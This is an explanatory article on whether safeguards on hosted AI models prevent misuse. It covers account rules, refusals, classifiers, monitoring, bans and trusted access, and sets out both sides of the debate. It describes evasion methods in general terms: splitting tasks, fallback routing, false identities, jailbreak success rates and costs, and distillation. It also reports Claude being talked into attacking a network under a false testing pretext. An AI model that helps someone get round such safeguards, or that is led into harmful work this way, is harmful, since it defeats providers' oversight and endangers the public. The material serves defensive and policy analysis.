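# Does access control on hosted AI models prevent misuse?

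## What access control on a hosted model consists of

When an AI model runs on its provider's servers, access control is everything the provider does to decide who may use the model and for what. It includes rules for opening an account, refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring of conversations, bans, and vetting of people who want more access than the public gets. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) rely on these measures because the same language model can help someone build a spreadsheet or write malware.

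Some people think access control only slows down a determined misuser, while others think it is the main way a laboratory can influence what people do with its models. Much of the disagreement is about what a provider can observe at each step.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. A hosted model is one whose developer keeps this file on its own servers, or a cloud company's, and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests and receive answers. If the developer instead publishes the file, anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. Claude is hosted, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also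 published the weights of some models.

*Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives an early theoretical account of hosting. Shevlane points out that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use. Hosting lets people use the tool without receiving the information. Shevlane divides the developer's controls into use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering the model or building their own copy. The use controls depend on the others, since a user who could retrain the model could train it to stop refusing requests. His main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an API. OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it disallowed (spam) and those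 it judged case by case (social media posts).

The provider of a hosted model can log users' requests, limit how often they make them, quickly tighten a filter, or withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company responded by removing both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Access resumed on 1 July.

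A developer cannot control access to a model once it has published the weights. It may train the model to refuse some requests before release, but anyone with the file can remove that training, and the developer has no log of what happens on other people's machines. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that the provider of a closed model often supplies the controls, while an open-weight model often arrives as a bare file and whoever runs it has to add them. A company that serves an open-weight model can add its own filters, but these apply only to its own customers. A developer can also see more of how a model is used when it hosts the model itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could report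 on suspicious biological research in September 2026 partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

### The layers, in the order a request meets them

Anthropic describes its safeguards as defence in depth, in which each layer should catch some of the misuse that the previous layer missed. Its plan for the "ASL-3" standard, a set of stricter protections against catastrophic misuse, includes real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response. Other providers may arrange their safeguards differently, but a request to a hosted model generally passes through a sequence like this.

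Access control starts with an account, which gives the provider an email address, a means of payment, a network address and, for a business, a company name. The provider can turn away whole regions on that basis. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT is available in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies in excluded regions still used Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic therefore extended its ban to firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those regions, wherever the firms operate. The provider cannot see who is at the keyboard. Anthropic shut everyone out in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. An account may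 also belong to a business that has built its own application on the model, in which case thousands of people may be using the model under one customer name.

The request next reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse certain tasks. Whether it refuses depends on the text of the conversation. The model cannot verify that a user who claims to be a nurse is one, and it ordinarily has no access to what the same person asked under another account. Users can also get it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse by wording them in certain ways, known as jailbreaks.

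Classifiers back up the model's refusals. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block those it scores as dangerous, so a request worded to get around the model's training must also get past the classifier. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the company can also steer the answer instead of blocking it, by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that accompany a user's text.

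Classifiers screen content, which often doesn't reveal what the user intends to do with it. Much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can help or harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, gives the example of information that could be used to make a biological weapon or a vaccine. A classifier strict enough to block the weapons work will also block some vaccine research, and a looser one will let some weapons work through. A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and reached a model called Mythos Preview through a route that had no blocking biological classifier running.

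A provider may keep a record of an exchange after the model has answered. Stored conversations allow cross-request monitoring, in which software judges many requests together, across sessions or accounts (research papers call this a stateful defence). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this monitoring with two examples. Some jailbreakers send hundreds of slight variations on a single prompt in the hope that one will work, and an espionage campaign may be visible only in the pattern of a long series of requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these records. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law requires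 it to keep.

Some business customers opt out of this layer through zero data retention, usually for confidentiality. The provider does not store their requests and answers, so live classifiers can still run but investigators have no conversations to review later. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement for its most capable models, then loosened the rule after business customers objected, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the terms in *Covered Models*, Anthropic still stores data for 30 days by default. Eligible customers can use Fable models without that storage for their own internal applications, as a stopgap until they can hold the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control. Zero data retention may still leave some data in storage, and CX Today advises buyers to ask whether the provider keeps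 logs, metadata and safety signals. Such data could help investigators link accounts even when they cannot read the conversations.

The next control is banning accounts, which happens after at least some of the misuse has taken place. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how staff detect concerning activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then close the accounts. A ban covers only the accounts the provider has linked, and the person may hold others. It also doesn't recover what the model has already supplied. For example, Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The ban stopped that person's design work on Claude but didn't affect the platform, because it ran on local models.

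The remaining layer gives some users more than the public gets. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. A trusted access programme like this lets a provider learn things it could not learn from a filter, above all which institution a user belongs to and what the work is for. The provider still does not see what happens to an answer afterwards, or whether an approved user has shared the login with a colleague.

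### Splitting and routing around

Suppose a pharmacy limits how much of a certain cold medicine each customer may buy, because makers of illegal drugs use it as raw material. A man who wants a large quantity can come in with a cough every few days and buy one packet. Only the total would worry the pharmacist. The man can also send friends, show a borrowed identity card, or go to another pharmacy that sets no limit.

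People who misuse hosted models can try to evade access control by splitting a task or by routing around the controls. In splitting, which research papers call decomposition, the user hides the purpose of the work by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and combining the results afterwards. Routing around the controls means hiding the user's identity or taking the request elsewhere. The user may open accounts under false names or buy access from a reseller, an intermediary that sells a hosted model to people its provider excludes. The user may also set up fallback routing, which sends whatever one model refuses to another model that will answer it.

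These methods defeat different layers of access control. Splitting a task across requests gets past refusals and classifiers because each request may contain nothing objectionable, and an identity check does not help if the account is genuine. The provider's best chance of detecting it is to examine the requests together. False identities defeat regional rules and bans, but every classifier can still check the text of the request. Fallback routing sends a refused request elsewhere, so the first provider may learn only that a user asked something and left. Users can also combine methods. If someone spreads the pieces of a task over ten purchased accounts, each account has a short record with nothing alarming in it, and cross-request monitoring works only if the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

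### Novices, criminals and state-linked teams

How well a layer of access control holds depends on who is trying to get past it. A novice wants to do something harmful and lacks the expertise, but may still have a basic technical background. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background. A skilled criminal already has the expertise and works for money. A state-linked team has salaried specialists, a budget, time, and often an affiliation with a respectable institution.

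Refusals and classifiers hinder novices most. Splitting a task into smaller requests requires knowing its parts, and checking the assembled result requires knowing roughly what a correct answer looks like. A skilled criminal has that knowledge and may also have stolen payment cards and API keys, so a refusal is more a nuisance than a barrier. Repeated bans may matter more, because they reduce the criminal's profit. A state-linked team can tolerate refusals and bans for a long time. It may care more about being discovered, since a rival government could then learn what it is working on.

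Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from amateurs, while capable groups phrase their requests to pass for ordinary science. The scientist typing the request may even believe the work is innocent. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Asking them about their purpose would not have exposed the weapons work, because they would have honestly described it as legitimate research.

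These groups overlap more than they used to. Anthropic reports that AI has closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals, so investigators can no longer reliably infer who is behind an attack from how sophisticated it is. It therefore makes sense to classify misusers by what they could do without the model.

### What makes a barrier meaningful

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth, and compares harm done with AI to harm done without AI. Access control needs a narrower comparison, because a person turned away by one provider still has search engines, textbooks, colleagues, rival hosted models and open-weight models. The provider can withhold only the uplift its own model gives over the best of these alternatives. A barrier is therefore meaningful, for a given person and task,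 when it withholds something that the person could not get about as easily elsewhere.

Anthropic used this standard in its own defence in June 2026. The company understood the government's order to be based on a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify a few minor software flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right, the safeguard failed, but the jailbreak provided very little that people couldn't already get from other models.

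A barrier can have four effects, which arguments about safeguards often fail to distinguish. Prevention means that the person never gets the help, from this model or any other. Delay means that the help comes later, which matters if defenders use the time, for example to patch software. Added difficulty means that evasion takes more money, labour and skill, which deters only people who don't think the result is worth the effort. Detection means that the provider learns of the attempt and can warn other companies or the authorities, even if the barrier did not stop the work.

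Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aims for Fable 5 were to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock only a narrow range of behavior or take a lot of resources to produce, and to catch successful ones quickly through monitoring.

The four effects can also work against each other. A person who is refused and switches to a model on his own hardware loses some time and perhaps some quality, but the provider can no longer monitor what he does.

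## The case that hosted safeguards are only a speed bump

A determined person whom one model refuses can often get the same help some other way, after a delay and some extra trouble. People who call hosted safeguards a speed bump expect most serious misusers to do exactly that, and they conclude that society should build its main defences outside the models. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People can split harmful work into requests that each look harmless.
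2. They can take a request that one model refuses to another model that will answer it.
3. Banned users can return under other identities.
4. Open-weight models match the abilities of hosted models within months.
5. Therefore, safeguards on hosted models delay misuse without preventing it.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The premise about open-weight models would be enough to make this case on its own, provided that people can run those models and remove their refusals. Even if nobody could trick a hosted model, a misuser would only have to wait until an open-weight model could do the same job. The UK government's AI Security Institute put that wait at four to eight months in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data.

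If open-weight models stopped keeping up with hosted ones, the argument would have to rest on splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking requests or switching between hosted models. Splitting is of little use to novices, who lack the expertise for it. Switching works only if another model is about as capable and less likely to refuse. Returning after a ban doesn't get a request past the classifiers, so it mainly lets a person continue using another method.

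The premises also imply very different delays. Splitting a task or finding a hosted model with weaker safeguards may take an afternoon, while waiting for an open-weight model takes months, which gives a software company time to fix far more flaws. Two people can therefore accept the conclusion and still disagree about how useful the safeguards are.

Jailbreaks would support the argument just as well as task splitting does, though they aren't on the list. A user who can get a refused answer by rewording the question doesn't need to split the task. Jailbreaks are also much easier to test than false identities or split tasks, so most published measurements are of jailbreaks.

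### How its holders put it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave an early version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their argument starts with the context a model lacks. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link, but the email itself is an ordinary message about something like an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They make the same point about biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be dual use.

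Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but they see missing context as the deeper problem. Better training can't give a model information about what someone will do with an email after copying it out of the chat window. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, where the content is harmful whatever the user's purpose. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and objected to blanket statements that exclude either.

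Narayanan and Kapoor were much less sceptical about the other parts of access control. They called the ability to monitor queries and identify malicious use afterwards a notable potential advantage of closed models, but added that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked. An investigator has the account's whole record, and may also have the resulting attack, as evidence of what the user intended. Their argument therefore gives good reason to doubt refusals but little reason to doubt investigations and bans.

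More recent versions of this argument focus more on open-weight models. Ramez Naam, an author and clean-energy investor, wrote in May 2026 that AI safety must be "at the ecosystem level, not (just) at the individual model level", because open-weight models exist and people can jailbreak them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2026) endorsed the post in *Co-sign*.

Security staff tend to reach the same view from experience with other software. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the engineer Jeff Crume says the industry is "fighting a losing battle and always will be", but that the battle is still worth fighting. His colleague Sophie Cunningham, who studies the dark web, calls writing standards for safeguards "a bit of a whack-a-mole", because nobody can foresee everything an attacker might try. In The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*,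 Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs an AI security company, says determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

They share a view about where the main defence should be, but none of them proposes removing the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to refuse is not useless, and Naam's "(just)" is consistent with that.

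### How often safeguards fail under pressure

Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, tested 15 hosted models from five developers. It sent each model about 2,000 single prompts and also held conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports that these multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 88.30 percent against the least resistant. Single prompts succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 percent of the time, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74 percent of single prompts and 24.68 percent of multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate, so a good result on one test does little to predict the result on the other.

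Cisco tested the base models without the filters that providers normally add, and these percentages don't estimate how often people misuse the products. Amy Chang, who leads the company's AI threat research, says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". In the single-prompt test, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice got through most often, and these are far less serious than help with a weapon. Cisco also has a commercial interest. In its own summary, it recommends protections outside the model and says the findings inform a product it sells.

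*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an automated tool that combines known jailbreaking methods. The tool sent four models several hundred thousand prompts asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among others. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated what an attacker using the tool would spend to find one. For Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The tool found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

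The two tests used different methods and different versions of the models, but they rank the four developers they have in common in a similar way:

| Developer | Conley and Chang: multi-turn attacks that succeeded | FAR.AI: cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11.16–16.20% (Claude models) | None found; estimated above $14,000 (Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 24.68% (GPT-5.4) | None found; estimated above $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
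| Google | 73.35% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 43.47% with reasoning mode on, 88.30% with it off (Grok 4.1 Fast) | $58 (Grok 4.5) |

FAR.AI cautions that its figures assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so a model that passed may still be vulnerable to others.

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how many hours experts need to bypass them. Its staff have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. However, jailbreaks now take longer to find. For biological requests, the experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known attack to jailbreak one model, but more than seven hours and a new attack to jailbreak a model released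 six months later. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, said in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear of such a change. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

The latest figure, from May 2026, is about six hours. That is how long Davies's team needed to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In 2025 the institute had generally found jailbreaks much easier to develop outside biology, so the new figure may mean that strong protection has spread to hacking requests. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the newspaper gives few details of the test.

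Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, experts could need far less time to break the next model, even if its safeguards are no weaker. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models, according to the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Failure rates, dollars and hours can each show that one model is harder to break than another, but none of them measures the chance that a real attacker will succeed.

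### Whether developers can buy robustness

Some developers' hosted models are much harder to break than others', which suggests that robustness depends roughly on how much a company invests in it. The speed-bump view would be hard to dispute if every model broke equally easily. FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence, and that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

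The UK AI Security Institute's data support this. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). More capable models are therefore not automatically more robust. The institute attributes robustness mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing their defences.

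Companies can also strengthen safeguards after someone breaks them. CybersecAsia reports that Anthropic re-released its withdrawn model with a new classifier, which the company says blocks the exploit more than 99 percent of the time. It also reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and that OpenAI added further detection and defences to GPT-5.6, the generation that later held out against FAR.AI. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such problems for a decade, was until recently pessimistic about defending models against people who intend harm. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is now relatively optimistic, partly because of monitors that read a model's reasoning and internal states.

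The main limit of this reply, which FAR.AI itself points out, is that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Public safety therefore depends heavily on the least protected capable model available. Anthropic can make Claude harder to break, but much of the benefit is lost if Grok can do the same job. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all developers, which governments could enforce by refusing to buy models that fall short. That could improve the weakest safeguards on hosted models. It would do much less about open-weight models, which the institute's testers found about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, according to the summary of Davies's talk.

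Spending more on safeguards also does little to stop requests that break no rule. However much a company spent on jailbreak defences, its model would still write the deadline email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example. A company may also sometimes prefer to leave a gap open. The Spokesman-Review describes how researchers got Claude to attack a computer network by telling it that they were testing the network's defences. If Anthropic closed that loophole, it might stop companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

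### Hardening society instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email. Against disinformation, social media companies could detect and label automated accounts.

They would also change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Since people can always misuse a model, testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do with it and warn defenders. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovered its model could run a whole cyberattack might be unable to prevent it and would have to admit releasing the model anyway. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

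In computer security, the main proposal is to find and patch flaws faster. Crume hopes that defenders will use AI to find zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about, before attackers do. The equivalent in biology is preparing for pandemics. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggested better ventilation in buildings and other public health measures. Existing viruses already justify these measures, which would also help against a pathogen made with AI. Defenses like these work regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

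Society's defences are also expensive, and people who didn't build the models would pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think developers should morally bear some of the cost, but they see no legal tool that would make them. Cutting spending on hosted safeguards also wouldn't automatically fund these defences, because developers pay for their own classifiers, while hospitals, schools and governments would pay for most of the ventilation. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats safeguards and society's defences as complements. It says developers can't control those defences but can share information, support defensive research and help set up early warning systems.

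Many people who hold the speed-bump view still support staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a small group before the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026 because the model could quickly find software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI later said it would do the same with similar technology. IBM, whose staff are very doubtful about guardrails, takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies to work together on vulnerabilities that AI finds.

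Supporting both is consistent, because if attackers will get a capability eventually, defenders benefit from having it first. The UK AI Security Institute calls the period before attackers can use a capability in practice an "adaptation buffer", and says that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can lengthen it. But defenders only get a head start if attackers can't use the model during that period, so staged release depends on access control holding for a while.

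### Whether a speed bump is worth having

A safeguard that attackers can get round is still worth having unless its drawbacks outweigh the delay, difficulty and detection it provides. People often skip this comparison and dismiss a safeguard just because attackers can get round it.

Delay can be enough to prevent harm. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need three weeks to install a repair. If safeguards keep criminals from finding the flaw for a month, the attack never succeeds, even though every criminal can find it by the fifth week. A month would help much less against a new pathogen if preparing for it took years. The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can act, so spending on patches and pandemic preparedness makes safeguards more useful.

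Most of the evidence for easy evasion also comes from experts who were free to keep trying. FAR.AI's low cost figures appear to cover the fees for sending prompts, but not the accounts an attacker might lose. Someone who sends thousands of dangerous requests gives the provider many chances to notice. FAR.AI describes a race in which the attacker may give up or get caught before finding a weak enough model. It is unclear how often providers win. The experts in The Spokesman-Review's article doubt that monitoring is reliable, since companies have to watch an enormous volume of activity and don't want to bar legitimate users.

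The inference holds for some uses. Refusing to write a persuasive email delays a phisher by a few minutes, rarely reveals who he is, and annoys everyone with an honest reason to ask for one. The effort is better spent on email scanners. The inference is much weaker for help with a biological weapon, because few ordinary users need the most dangerous answers and even a small chance of stopping an attack is worth a lot.

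## The case that access control is the main lever of frontier laboratories

The best evidence for access control also concerns help with biological weapons. Supporters of access control agree that attackers can get round safeguards, but they argue that a laboratory has few other ways to influence how people use a finished model, and that it loses most of those when it publishes the weights.

Much of this is compatible with the speed-bump view that society's main defences belong outside the model. A laboratory can't build most of those defences, but it can close an account or switch off a model. Someone could therefore think that access control is the main thing a laboratory can do but only a small part of what keeps the public safe. The two sides disagree about how much harm a laboratory can prevent this way.

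### What a developer gives up by publishing

When Shevlane set out the idea of structured access in 2022, researchers who were concerned about misuse mostly debated which information about a model to publish and which to withhold. He thought selective publication worked for facts, since a government can disclose one fact and keep another secret. He thought it worked badly for software, because anyone who knows enough to use a model for good also knows enough to misuse it. His example is the chatbot DialoGPT. Microsoft's researchers worried that it would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the code that made it produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

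A developer that hosts its model can allow some uses and refuse others. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA for customers and screen each order, so that customers get the DNA without getting the machine that makes it. Only a host can watch how people use the model, repair its safeguards after release, and withdraw access if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights can't control who gets them, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on.

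Developers are bad at predicting what a new technology will do, so being able to withdraw access is valuable. A model that seems safe at release may become dangerous a year later, when someone builds a tool that works well with it. Shevlane also considered locking models that run on users' own machines, for example by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key. He called this an uphill struggle, and even if it worked, the developer couldn't monitor what users did.

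Hosting doesn't fully prevent copying. A user can save a model's answers and train another model on them, which researchers call distillation. Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each user can make, but a company with thousands of accounts can get around it. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba, and warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

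### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest example of a withdrawal is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including its own foreign employees. *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, and describes it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, it turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

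The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to its older models, including the small Haiku 4.5, and to some competitors' models, and found that all of them could write that code. Anthropic had already objected that if every company had to recall models over such a narrow jailbreak, the industry would essentially stop releasing new ones.

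On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments Anthropic announced include giving the government early access to powerful new models and telling it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

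If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world could have downloaded them before the order arrived, and nobody could have recalled the copies. Hosting also let Anthropic repair the safeguards by adding a new classifier, trained to block Amazon's technique, that applied to everyone who returned to Fable 5 in July. But the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

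Anthropic accepts some of these false alarms on purpose, because blocking many requests that are probably harmless leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then gets answers only to requests in that margin, and Anthropic thinks this is all Amazon's technique did.

The suspension is weaker evidence that withdrawing a model prevents harm. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone who wanted to find those particular flaws could have used another model throughout June. Meanwhile, customers could not use Fable 5 for their ordinary work.

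In the episode, Shevlane expected critics to object that hosting concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling AI. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model spreads power, because it lets people use the model as they like without giving them a say in how others use it. People who already have power may benefit most, since an employee, for example, can't use AI surveillance on the boss.

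In June 2026 a government took control, but without the settled rules that Shevlane had in mind. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this order didn't meet that standard. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also faced a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes Anthropic's settlement with the administration as a fragile truce.

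### How classifiers limited a bird flu researcher

A host can also let people use a weak model for a subject while blocking the same work on its strong ones. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains the best example. In May, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States was using Claude to study how a highly dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Such research can help health authorities recognise a threatening natural strain early, but someone could also use the knowledge to create a dangerous strain, and a laboratory accident could do great harm.

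A researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude gained access by connecting through servers in the United States and using an anonymous email address. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data and writing up the work.

These exchanges all used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models. The company had put lighter safeguards on older models because they had tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic judged the help the researcher got to be "primarily clerical", and substantially less than a stronger model would have given. The regional rules failed, and the researcher worked with Claude for weeks, but the classifiers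 still limited how much Claude could contribute.

This example calls for caution. Anthropic describes the help as clerical but includes "study ideation and design", which most scientists would consider part of the science. The research was also at a very early stage, so there is no finished work to check the estimate against. And Anthropic can see only what happened on Claude, so its estimate leaves out any harder questions the researcher took to another company's model.

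How much the barrier hindered the researcher also depends on the alternatives. Being limited to Sonnet 4 is a minor inconvenience if the researcher can download a better model without such safeguards.

The classifiers work only on the subjects they cover. In the report's cases on toxins and pox viruses, they let most or all of the work through because Anthropic had not built them to block it.

### Why there are almost no cases on Fable or Mythos

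Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but only approved partners can use it. The near absence of cases is therefore what we would expect if access control works.

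We would also expect a lack of known cases if few people had used the models yet. The public had Fable 5 for three days in June and then for July and August, about nine weeks out of nine months. Investigators also need time to find misuse, so they may not yet have noticed someone who started in August. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Fable 5's adoption as relatively low. Price may be one reason, since from 8 July subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits. Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* that Anthropic gave the first version of Mythos to about 40 companies, so the lack of Mythos cases may be due more to the choice of users than to the quality of any filter.

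But newness can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5 and appears in the report, in the pox virus case. Opus 5 may have had more users, or its safeguards may have been easier to satisfy. The count may also slightly understate misuse of Fable. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 4.8, so some misuse that began on Fable could be recorded as misuse of Opus 4.8.

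The distillation attempt is better evidence for access controls than the absence of other cases, because it shows what happened when someone tried. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company with plenty of money and expertise, wanted to copy Fable's hacking abilities into its own models. According to Anthropic, the safeguards made Fable's answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US laboratory's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

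But Zhipu continued the project. Anthropic protected Fable, and the other laboratory's model became the main target, which is the problem FAR.AI had pointed out.

There may also be other exceptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions a White House claim that another Chinese company, Moonshot, had distilled Fable. If that is true, Anthropic either missed the campaign or left it out.

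### What providers see that governments do not

Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats that governments and international organisations can't. People who want useful help from a model have to explain what they are doing, so they paste in plans, code and internal documents. An intelligence service might need an informant to get the same material.

Several cases in the report show how much users reveal. One user in an operation that compiled files on religious leaders said he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. A Chinese state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual on the method, which Anthropic's investigators found. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The Next Web notes that Anthropic could tell the group had test-fired a rocket and that the test had apparently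 failed.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It described most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for harm. McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that all 35 involved potentially concerning activity, a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

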